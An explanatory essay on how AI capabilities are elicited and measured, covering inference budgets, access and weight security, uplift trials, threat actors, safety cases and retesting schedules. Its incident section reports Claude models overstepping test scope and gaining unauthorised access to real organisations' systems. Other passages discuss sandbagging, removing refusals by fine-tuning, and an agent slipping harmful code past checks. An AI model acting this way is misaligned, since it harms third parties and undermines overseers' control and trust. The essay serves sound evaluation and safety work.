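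Recent results from METR suggest where this kind of self-checking may fail. In November 2026, METR updated its time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using much longer tasks than before and some that call for judgement. Progress on tasks with a checkable result was as fast as ever. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

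The models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A larger budget might still raise a low score on such a task, but weak judgement makes extra tokens harder to use. A model that is poor at scoring philosophical arguments would also be poor at picking the best of twenty it had written, or at noticing that its latest draft was worse than the one before. METR's staff could do the picking, but then each extra attempt would take expert time as well as tokens. Tillman likewise expects higher ceilings in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where partial progress is easy to recognise,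 and thinks that compute extrapolation will spread to other fields as models get better at judging small differences in quality.

### What a success costs

Attempts with large token budgets can be inexpensive. With a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI's attempts at cyber tasks cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. Irregular paid from under $1 to nearly $100 for attempts of up to 1,000 steps. Most of the cost of an evaluation comes from running many tasks several times each, which an attacker with a single target doesn't need to do.

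Irregular measures the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose tokens cost $0.40 per million and every attempt uses its whole budget:

| Budget per attempt | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | $0.40 | 1% | $40 |
| 10 million tokens | $4 | 20% | $20 |
| 50 million tokens | $20 | 25% | $80 |

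These numbers are invented, but UK AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise on difficult tasks. Almost every attempt fails with a very small budget, and with a very large one the agent spends most of the extra tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. In this example, someone with $20 would do better to buy five medium-sized attempts than one long one, provided they could recognise a success. The 50-million-token budget is worth its price on tasks that no shorter attempt can solve.

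High spending on a task also doesn't show that the task is close to the limit of a model's ability. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that people also cost twice as much when a job takes twice as long. The post predicts that an AI's costs will rise in the same way up to a certain length of task, after which each further gain will take more and more computation. If a week-long task takes a billion tokens, that may simply reflect the task's length. At the rate of $60 for 50 million tokens, the task would cost $1,200, which is less than many software engineers earn in a week.

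Prices also change. As AISI points out, budgets that are prohibitively expensive at one time may become affordable as the cost per token falls.

Suppose that breaking into a particular kind of well-defended network takes $100 million of computation today, a sum that few besides states would spend on an attack, and that this cost falls 13-fold a year. The same attack would cost about $7.7 million after one year, $590,000 after two, $46,000 after three and $3,500 after four, when an individual could afford it.

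The 13-fold rate is only an assumption, and the cost of a real attack might fall more slowly, especially if defenders improve their networks in the meantime. Some of the fall might also come from newer models that need fewer tokens. The cost of getting the same result from one fixed set of weights would then fall less, but it would still fall as computation got cheaper. If an evaluator sets the budget B in dollars rather than tokens, the latent capability of those weights can therefore rise from year to year without anyone changing them. If a developer finds that $1,000 worth of tokens isn't enough for an attack, that result applies only at that year's prices, and anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can try again when $1,000 buys more tokens.

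## From what a model can do to what people do with it

Cheaper computation makes a dangerous ability easier to use, but only for people who have access to the model. Even with access, they may not know what to ask or how to judge the answer, and the system may lack a necessary tool, refuse the request, cost too much or fail halfway through. Because of these obstacles, a model that does well on a test may have little effect in the world. Most of the obstacles can change after release, and the developer controls only some of them.

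### Access, tools and safeguards

People without access to a model can't use it, however high its latent capability. Anthropic initially withheld one of its models, Claude Mythos, from the public. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company considered it too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding serious software flaws.

A company that runs a model on its own computers (a host) can also withdraw it later, and a government can force it to. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut users off from Claude Fable 5 almost overnight. Users regained access on 1 July, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article. Sharkey and colleagues recommend opening access in stages, first to trusted evaluators and later to the public, with an audit before each stage. This lets evaluators look for dangerous abilities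 while the host can still stop the release.

Control over affordances is more divided. The host decides which tools its own chatbot has, but a business customer can connect the same model to its customer records, code and payment system. An ordinary user can upload a manual or let the system use a web browser. A system can therefore gain affordances long after release without the developer's knowledge.

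A host can at any time change its filters or retrain a model to refuse more or fewer requests, subject to any legal duties it has. Refusals and filters both work badly when the same question could come from a student or a poisoner. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a test by the data company Scale AI with 600 such chemistry questions. The more than 30 models tested often identified a question as potentially dangerous but still answered most of the time. Making a model refuse more of these questions would also turn away legitimate chemists.

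A host can also watch for misuse and close the accounts of people who attempt it. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that automatically monitors business customers' use without retaining their data.

Price and rate limits restrict some uses more than others. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task when it earned the leading score on a set of benchmarks. The model also took more than four minutes to start its reply. Few people would wait that long for a customer-service chatbot, so a company using Fable 5.2 for customer service would have to give it a smaller budget and accept a lower effective capability. The delay and price would matter little to an attacker with one valuable target. A host can change its prices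 and limits overnight, and users can sometimes get around a limit by opening several accounts.

### Reliability and the user's skill

Small error rates compound over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 32-step attack right 95% of the time, and a single failure ends the attempt. It completes the attack about 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 72% of the time. But if the agent can recognise a failed step and retry it once, its success rate at 95% per step rises to about 92%. A better scaffold can add that check, so customers and attackers, as well as the developer, can improve reliability after release. Some mistakes can't be retried, however, such as a step that alerts the defenders.

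Automatic scoring can also miss faults that matter to the people who use the work. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes* that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed a standard test. It concluded that such scores can overstate how useful agents are when they get no further elicitation or human feedback. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

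The user decides what to ask and has to notice when an answer is wrong. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages, which means much of their use had little to do with the hard problems evaluators test models on. The scientists followed up after about a third of their requests, for instance to have the model check or revise its work, and more often when a request needed more expertise. A novice with the same model may not realise that anything needs checking. Users get better with practice, and a host can help by designing a product that demands less skill.

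### Hosted models and copied weights

Anyone with a copy of the weights can remove many of these filters. The table compares a model that people can reach only through its host with one whose weights other people have.

| Filter | Who can change it on a hosted model | Who can change it once others have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The host, or a government | Anyone with a copy can share it, and nobody can reliably recall the copies |
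| Affordances | The host, its customers and users | Whoever runs a copy |
| Refusals and filters | The host | Whoever runs a copy |
| Price and rate limits | The host | No host sets limits, but each user needs enough hardware |
| Reliability | The host, with a new model, and customers, with a better scaffold | Whoever runs a copy, including by fine-tuning it |
| User's skill | Users, with help from the product's design | Users, who also need the skill to run the model |

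A company that hosts a model can still respond after learning that it underestimated what the model can do. If a customer finds a scaffold that brings out a dangerous ability, the host can add a filter, restrict the tool or suspend the account. A developer that has published the weights can do none of this for copies already in circulation, so anyone with a copy can exploit any elicitation gap the developer missed before release.

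Published and stolen weights differ mainly in who has them. Anyone can download published weights, and users can share better scaffolds or versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. A thief may keep stolen weights secret, so fewer people can misuse them. But those few may have plenty of money and skill, and defenders may not know who they are, so Sharkey and colleagues want developers to track and secure every copy of the most capable weights.

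Cost and skill still affect how people can use a model after its weights are published. Running a large model requires expensive hardware, so many people use published weights through a hosting company, which can add its own filters. Those filters restrict casual users more than people who can rent the hardware and run the model privately.

### Tests that reached real systems

Affordances can also change by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected the models to the internet. In the notation used earlier, the testers had recorded one configuration, c, but were running another, so the models' contextual and reachable capabilities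 were greater than the testers believed.

Anthropic needed several searches to find out which tests had been affected. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). It later discovered that this search had missed some tests with internet access, and found a fourth incident among them. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

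The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident while testing whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

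The testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks in all these tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' behaviour, including motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in order to complete a narrow task.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it was able to resume most testing.

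Realistic elicitation is itself risky. To find out what a capable attacker could do, a tester removes a strong model's safeguards and gives it attack tools. The resulting system can be more dangerous than any product on sale. Cutting its internet connection makes the test safer, but the score may then not reflect what an attacker with a connection could achieve.

*Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian government's guidance for such tests, recommends limiting agents' permissions, using credentials that expire quickly and practising an emergency shutdown. It also advises against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed illustrate the problem with prompts, since a model can be told that it has no internet connection and still have one.

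### Novices in the laboratory and at the keyboard

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Testing a model alone can't measure this, so researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the system and compare the results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. One group of 76 could use the internet, while the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, such as growing human cells and assembling DNA. The trial used a harmless stand-in virus, and staff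 taught the participants safety but no laboratory techniques.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models reducing the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

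Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of participants would succeed with models and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25. The trial's results are consistent with that ratio, but they rule out a success rate as high as 27% for people like these, with these models and this much time. If the true rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

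Other results suggest that the models helped a little. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner, and their group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

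The participants' records suggest why the effect was small. Models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and named the wrong materials, and novices may not know enough to spot such errors. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture to them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

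Novices gained much more on biology tasks that they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert results.

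Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Sehwag reports similar results in chemistry. With a model's help, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry raised their scores from about 32% to about 48%, but models alone averaged about 50% and the best reached about 67%. User skill can therefore limit a system's performance even when the work involves no manual skill.

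### Programmers who won't work without AI

Trials that compare work with and without AI are becoming harder to run. In METR's data from February to June 2025, AI tools made experienced software developers 20% slower. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe a second experiment that they judged unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the experiment probably missed some of those who benefit most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have put off others. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

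METR's next design gave every participant an AI model. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of active work to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone did the same task, participants couldn't choose work that suited AI. But nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with having none.

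A better model may make less difference in a programmer's ordinary work. According to Pipeline Mag, Yining Hua of Harvard treated the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 as a natural experiment. Developers had to go back to an older model, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, but the rate at which projects accepted their code barely changed. Starting to use a coding agent at all made a much larger difference. The study is observational and measured something different from METR's pilot. Accepted code also depends on what developers choose to work on and how quickly colleagues review it, so a model can speed up one demanding task without visibly changing a month's output.

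### Open and covert persuasion

The way someone uses an AI system can matter as much as their skill. Suppose a tester measures persuasion by having a chatbot argue openly for a policy in a single conversation. A propagandist might instead have the chatbot slip the same arguments into conversations about other topics over several weeks. Even with the same weights, the tester's result could be a poor guide to how far the covert campaign would shift opinion.

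The covert campaign might be less persuasive, because an openly persuasive conversation keeps a person's attention on the arguments, while someone using a chatbot for other things may encounter the topic only occasionally. But it might be more persuasive if people are less on guard against arguments they don't recognise as persuasion. The tester would have to measure the covert use directly to find out. Even a small shift could matter in a close vote if a widely used chatbot produced it across a whole electorate.

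### Old models and ordinary users

Trials with people take so long that their results can be out of date on publication. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time its results appeared in February 2026. The participants had four hours of training in using models, and the rules barred them from studying the tasks between sessions. A determined attacker could practise for months, build a scaffold or recruit someone with laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

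These are good reasons not to apply the trial's estimate of uplift to current models or skilled attackers. But trials can also show where people get stuck, which benchmarks that test only the model can't do. Written questions can't show whether a novice will notice a wrong DNA sequence, or whether someone who has read the right instructions can keep cells alive.

Skilled users do not necessarily gain more from AI than ordinary ones. They can get better work out of a model, but they need it less because they can already do much of the task themselves. In METR's first study, AI tools slowed down experienced developers. A determined novice might gain more than either an expert or the students in the laboratory trial, but none of these studies tested determined novices.

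Cheaper studies could keep up with new models more easily. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing people on a set of tasks with the latest AI whenever a new model comes out. It estimates that a study with 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much for experts in fields such as cybersecurity.

The proposal saves money by estimating how long each task would take without AI instead of measuring it. If the estimate is 80 hours but the task really takes 40, and a person with AI finishes it in one hour, the calculated speed-up will be 80-fold when the true figure is 40-fold. A comparison between two models would still be valid, because the same estimate applies to both.

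## Which capability a claim of danger should refer to

Uplift trials measure how much particular people gain from a particular system. A company about to release a model also has to consider people who would never join a trial and systems that nobody has built yet. Its claim that the model is or isn't dangerous could refer to the best performance anyone could ever elicit from the weights, the performance of the system it plans to deploy, or what a stated threat actor (a person or group who might misuse the model) could elicit with stated resources over a stated period.

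### The best performance anyone could elicit

The argument for judging a model by its worst case is clearest when a developer publishes the weights, because it cannot take them back. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose judging a published model by what a well-resourced attacker could get from it through fine-tuning, and a hosted model by the system its provider intends to run. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

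Tse and colleagues describe four groups who might use published weights: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. Publication gives the weights to all of them at once. The weaker groups don't have to do the difficult work themselves, since a professional team can remove the safeguards and share the result for anyone to download.

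Theft supports the same conclusion, because a thief has no reason to keep the company's filters or system prompt. Later discoveries support it too, because a scaffold invented next year will work on weights copied this year.

OpenAI tried to measure the worst case before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025 (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The company first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without making the model noticeably less able. It then trained the model further on biology, with a web browser, and on hacking, with 264 practice challenges.

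The extra training had a large effect in biology. On one set of questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. No version could break through any of the simulated networks without hints, mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model fell short of the company's "High" danger threshold in both fields.

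If models were judged by the most that anyone could ever elicit from them, nearly all would count as dangerous. There is always another prompt, data set or scaffold to try, and with unlimited training almost any weights could learn almost anything. A real test has to stop somewhere, and the testers make an assumption about the attacker when they choose where.

Wallace and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who has technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That limit is sensible, because anyone who could train such a model would have little use for OpenAI's. They also admit that they may have missed some of the model's ability, since their data sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't try training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining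 data. Their "worst case" is therefore an estimate of what one well-funded attacker could have done in 2025.

### The system in use

A model's weights cause harm only when someone runs them in a system with particular tools and permissions, which is a reason to measure the capability of that system rather than of the weights. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already assess systems this way when they write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will operate. For an AI system, that setting includes who can use it and how.

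An AI system's access can matter more than its ability. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, cite two accidents that had nothing to do with AI. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and caused losses of over $460 million. Neither accident took unusual skill; in each, somebody had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed. An AI agent with the same access could do similar damage by mistake, even if it did poorly on every hacking test.

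Testing the deployed system also catches problems that a test of the bare model would miss. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares models called directly with the same models inside scaffolds. On the paper's mix of four tests, a simple scaffold that splits a task into parts and combines the results led to roughly one extra unsafe outcome in every 14 cases.

A company can change a deployed system overnight, and users may find ways around its default settings. A low score for today's product is therefore weak evidence of what next month's version could do, and almost no evidence of what someone could do with stolen weights.

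People easily confuse a claim about the product with a claim about the weights. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of an argument that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The argument rests partly on the system being trained to refuse harmful requests. Refusals are evidence only about the unmodified system, as OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows.

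*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inability arguments from control arguments. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions, while in a control argument the developer claims only that it couldn't do so under the restrictions in place. A control argument requires secure weights, because anyone who stole them could run the AI without those restrictions.

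### What a stated threat actor could elicit

If a claim of danger specifies a threat actor, evaluators know when to stop elicitation and don't have to assume that attackers will use the product as its maker intended. In the notation used earlier, the attacker's skill and access determine the configurations in E, and their money and time determine the budget B. OpenAI has adopted a version of this approach. Its policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is to estimate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract", including through fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

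The number of attempts an attacker can make also depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts without anyone noticing. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders, so the same person with the same money may get only a few.

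A claim of danger needs to state the time period it covers, because attackers improve. A group that can't get dangerous help from a model this month may be able to within a year, as the group gains practice, computation gets cheaper and other people publish better scaffolds.

A weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose the threat actor. A developer that wants a reassuring result can test only what a lone novice could do in a weekend. Even an honest evaluator may misjudge an attacker's resources, since a government's hackers may have private collections of software flaws to train a model on. Once weights are public, a novice can also use anything that more skilled people make and share, so testing only what novices can do for themselves would understate the danger.

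For deliberate misuse, a claim of danger should refer to what a stated threat actor could get the system to do. Readers can at least see and dispute the choice of actor, which they can't do when a company says only that its model is "not dangerous". The "best anyone could elicit" is a usable standard if "anyone" means the strongest attacker worth planning for. Accidents may involve no attacker at all, so claims about them should refer to the system in use, with its actual permissions.

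### Standing in for attackers

Evaluators use a red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, to estimate what terrorists could get from a model, since they can't test it with real ones. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer distinguishes an upper bound on what people could get a model to do from one on what the model might do by itself.

An upper bound on what attackers could get a model to do can be estimated by comparing their labour and skill with the red team's. If the red team does more work than the attackers and is at least as skilled, they will probably not elicit anything that it could not. Clymer's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model. In three months, such a team does 25 person-years of work. The comparison would be much less reassuring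 if the attacker were a large state.

A red team's result also becomes less reliable with time, because it shows only what people could do with the methods known on the day of the test. A year later, a lone attacker can download scaffolds and training methods that thousands of researchers have developed since, and no company can hire a red team to match the whole research community. But the red team can read the same papers, and if it repeats the test with the new methods, it should again do better than the lone attacker. Retesting works as long as the company controls the weights and can restrict the model if a new test shows that it is dangerous.

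It is harder to put an upper bound on what a model might do by itself, because there are no human attackers whose efforts evaluators could try to exceed. Something in deployment, such as an unusual instruction or an unexpected opportunity, might bring out dangerous behaviour that never appeared in testing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that evaluators would have to get close to the "true limit" of the model's abilities, and they saw no way to show that anyone had done so.

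Evaluators may underestimate a model if they train it to copy human experts, because the model may do best with strategies no human would think to show it. Clymer notes that on one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did. Evaluators can also underestimate what a model might do by itself if it deliberately underperforms and their training fails to correct this.

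### How an inability argument works

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an inability argument for cyberattacks in full. Somebody using their template would take these steps:

1. Describe an attack by its attacker, method and target. In their example, a person with some technical background but no expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
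2. Choose proxy tasks, which are safe to run but test the skills the attack needs. For hacking, these can be capture-the-flag challenges.
3. Set a pass mark by finding out how well people of different skill levels do on the same tasks. In the example, the model must not lift the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
4. Run the tests with as much elicitation as the attacker could manage. Some tests should have people using the model and others should have it working as an agent, because an attacker might build one.
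5. Defend the result by showing that the attacks cover the serious risks, that the tasks are good proxies and that the testers tried hard enough.

The template starts with the easiest attacks that could cause serious harm. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones. Entirely new kinds of attack can't be tested for in advance, so the developer promises to watch for them after release and take the model offline if necessary. A developer can't take a model offline once its weights are public.

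The argument is sound only if all five steps are. If each had an independent 90% chance of being sound, the argument would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵). The proxy tasks are an obvious weak point because a model may fail them and still help an attacker whose route doesn't require the skills they test.

Google DeepMind made a later argument of this kind in 2025 about Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could cause harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it had both a basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human expert, and that tests showed it didn't have both.

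Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing DeepMind's argument and found its scope unclear. DeepMind didn't make clear whether "the model" included scaffolds, memory and tools. It said the argument covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or a company of about 185,000 people that runs Search, Android and Gmail. It also didn't explain what would make the argument lapse, although it was working to improve some of the skills in question because they make products more useful. The reviewers judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model lacked the behaviours tested, but only weak evidence that it lacked the ability to cause harm in deployment.

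METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max less directly. It projected what agents could do on its benchmarks and compared this with the ability it thought serious harm would require. It treated the projections as rough upper limits because agents rarely do as well in practical work as on benchmarks. Better elicitation could still raise the benchmark scores, so METR's conclusion holds only if the messiness of real work lowers performance by more than better elicitation would raise it. METR's experience with earlier agents suggests that it does, but this may not hold for new ones.

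An outside evaluator also has to take some facts on trust. METR assumed, on OpenAI's word, that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. For the earlier GPT-5, METR had introduced an "assurance checklist" of questions for the developer, and its *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its measurements.

### Safety margins and retesting

Since no red team finds everything, a developer needs a safety margin between the ability it measured and the ability that would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this margin with easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that can barely manage the first few steps of an attack is unlikely to complete it with a better scaffold, but a small improvement may be enough for one that fails only at the last step.

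The margin should cover the improvements that the developer expects before the next test. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of better prompts and scaffolds, plus further training with about a tenth of the computation used in pretraining. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. If the gains are steady, the longest safe gap between tests is:

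months until retest = (dangerous score − measured score) ÷ expected gain per month

If a score of 20% is dangerous, the measured score is 12% and the score rises by one percentage point a month, the developer has eight months before it reaches 20%. If the score rises twice as fast, the developer has four months, so a cautious developer would retest well before the eight months are up.

Some changes call for a new test even when none is scheduled. Tse and colleagues list changes to the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools and form of release. A surprising result can also be a reason to test more often. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that model family, states that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the company's critical levels but was significantly better than its predecessors at helping with cyberattacks. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work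 on safeguards.

A developer that publishes weights can retest the model but can't act on a bad result, so its safety margin has to last for as long as people might use the model. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower danger thresholds for published models than for hosted ones. They apply the lower threshold to the model as released, with its safeguards in place. If an evaluator has already removed the safeguards and fine-tuned the model, using the lower threshold as well could count the same danger twice. A lower threshold may still be justified because more people will have access and nobody can watch what they do.

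### One model, four decisions

A hypothetical company has trained a model that is good at hacking. It tests the model on simulated business networks, having decided in advance that no likely attacker should be able to use it to break into 20% or more of them. It expects better methods to raise any attacker's success rate by about one percentage point a month. The company has to decide whether to publish the weights, whether to sell access to a hosted version, and whether to use the model for its own programming. Later it has to investigate an accident.

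| Decision | What the company measures | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Break-ins by a criminal group with the weights, $1 million and a year | 16% (limit 20%) | Don't publish |
| Open hosted access | Break-ins by an outsider with a paid account, $5,000 and three months | 6% (limit 20%) | Open, and retest every six months |
| Use it inside the company | Harmful changes to software that get past the company's checks | 6% (limit 1%) | Add another check first |
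| Review an incident | Repeat failures by the customer's system as it was that day | 20 of 50 runs | Fix the customer's tool |

Before deciding whether to publish the weights, the company has a red team stand in for the criminal group. The team fine-tunes the model and breaks into 16% of the networks. That is below the limit, but if the success rate rises by one percentage point a month, it will reach 20% in four months, and the company won't be able to withdraw the weights. It therefore decides not to publish. It might publish a model that scored 1%, because the gains with the same weights would eventually stop and defenders will improve too.

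The company might also decide differently if equally capable weights were already public, because publishing its own would then add little danger. OpenAI took this kind of comparison into account when it released gpt-oss. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds only a little to the last.

If the company opens hosted access, an outsider can write clever prompts and build a scaffold, but can't fine-tune the model or switch off the company's monitoring. Under those conditions, the red team breaks into 6% of the networks. At the expected rate, an outsider would take 14 months to reach the limit, so testing every six months leaves a good margin. If a test goes badly, the company can add filters or close accounts.

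The company can also use hosting to learn more before it makes a decision it can't reverse. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then more people got hosted access, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety tests.

**Using the model inside the company.** The company wants an agent that can write and release software, so the agent already has the access that an outside attacker would have to gain. The danger is closer to the CrowdStrike accident than to a break-in. The company follows METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, which proposes asking whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm undetected.

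Testers instruct the agent to slip harmful changes into a copy of the company's software. In 60% of attempts it writes a change that works, and automatic checks catch 90% of those, so 6% of attempts succeed. The company's limit is 1%, because one bad update could reach every customer. The company adds a human reviewer who catches 90% of what the automatic checks miss, which brings the rate down to 0.6%. The agent's weights and skill have not changed. The estimate is cautious in assuming that the agent tries to do harm every time, but it could still be too low if the agent finds a method that the testers didn't think of.

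**Reviewing an incident.** Two months after hosted access opens, a shop's customer-service agent built on the model gives a stranger access to other people's accounts. The investigators rebuild the shop's system with the same prompt, tools and settings, and send it the stranger's messages. The agent hands over an account in 20 of 50 runs. They find that the shop had connected a tool that resets passwords without checking who is asking. When they add an identity check, the failure doesn't happen in any of 50 runs, though that result is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

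The break-in figures don't help explain this incident, because the stranger needed no hacking skill from the model. A report that the model was "safe for hosted access" was right about the attack it covered, but the shop's system was still unsafe.

The company can therefore say without contradiction that its model is too dangerous to publish, safe enough to host, and not yet safe enough for its own programmers to rely on. It would contradict itself if it used the 6% from hosted access to defend publishing the weights, because that figure applies only if attackers don't have them. Two red teams' results would also conflict if the second team, with the same access, money and time, broke into 25% of the same networks. At least one result would then be a poor estimate of what the outsider could do, most likely because the first team had missed something.

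The decision to host the model also depends on keeping the weights secure. If criminals steal them, the relevant figure becomes 16% instead of 6%, and it will reach the limit in four months even though the company chose not to publish them.

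## What laws and company safety frameworks ask evaluators to measure

The hypothetical company chose its own measure for each decision, but laws and published policies partly determine that choice for real developers. Some of these rules concern the weights, some concern a system in use, and some concern what a particular kind of attacker could gain. The same document often mixes all three, sometimes using the word "model" for all of them.

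### How the EU decides which models need testing

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act ties to "high-impact capabilities". Article 3 defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The definition applies to the model, not to products built on it. It is also relative, so a model that led the field in 2024 might not meet it today, even though it could help a criminal just as much. The word "recorded" implies that somebody has tested the leading models, but the definition doesn't specify a scaffold or a budget for those tests.

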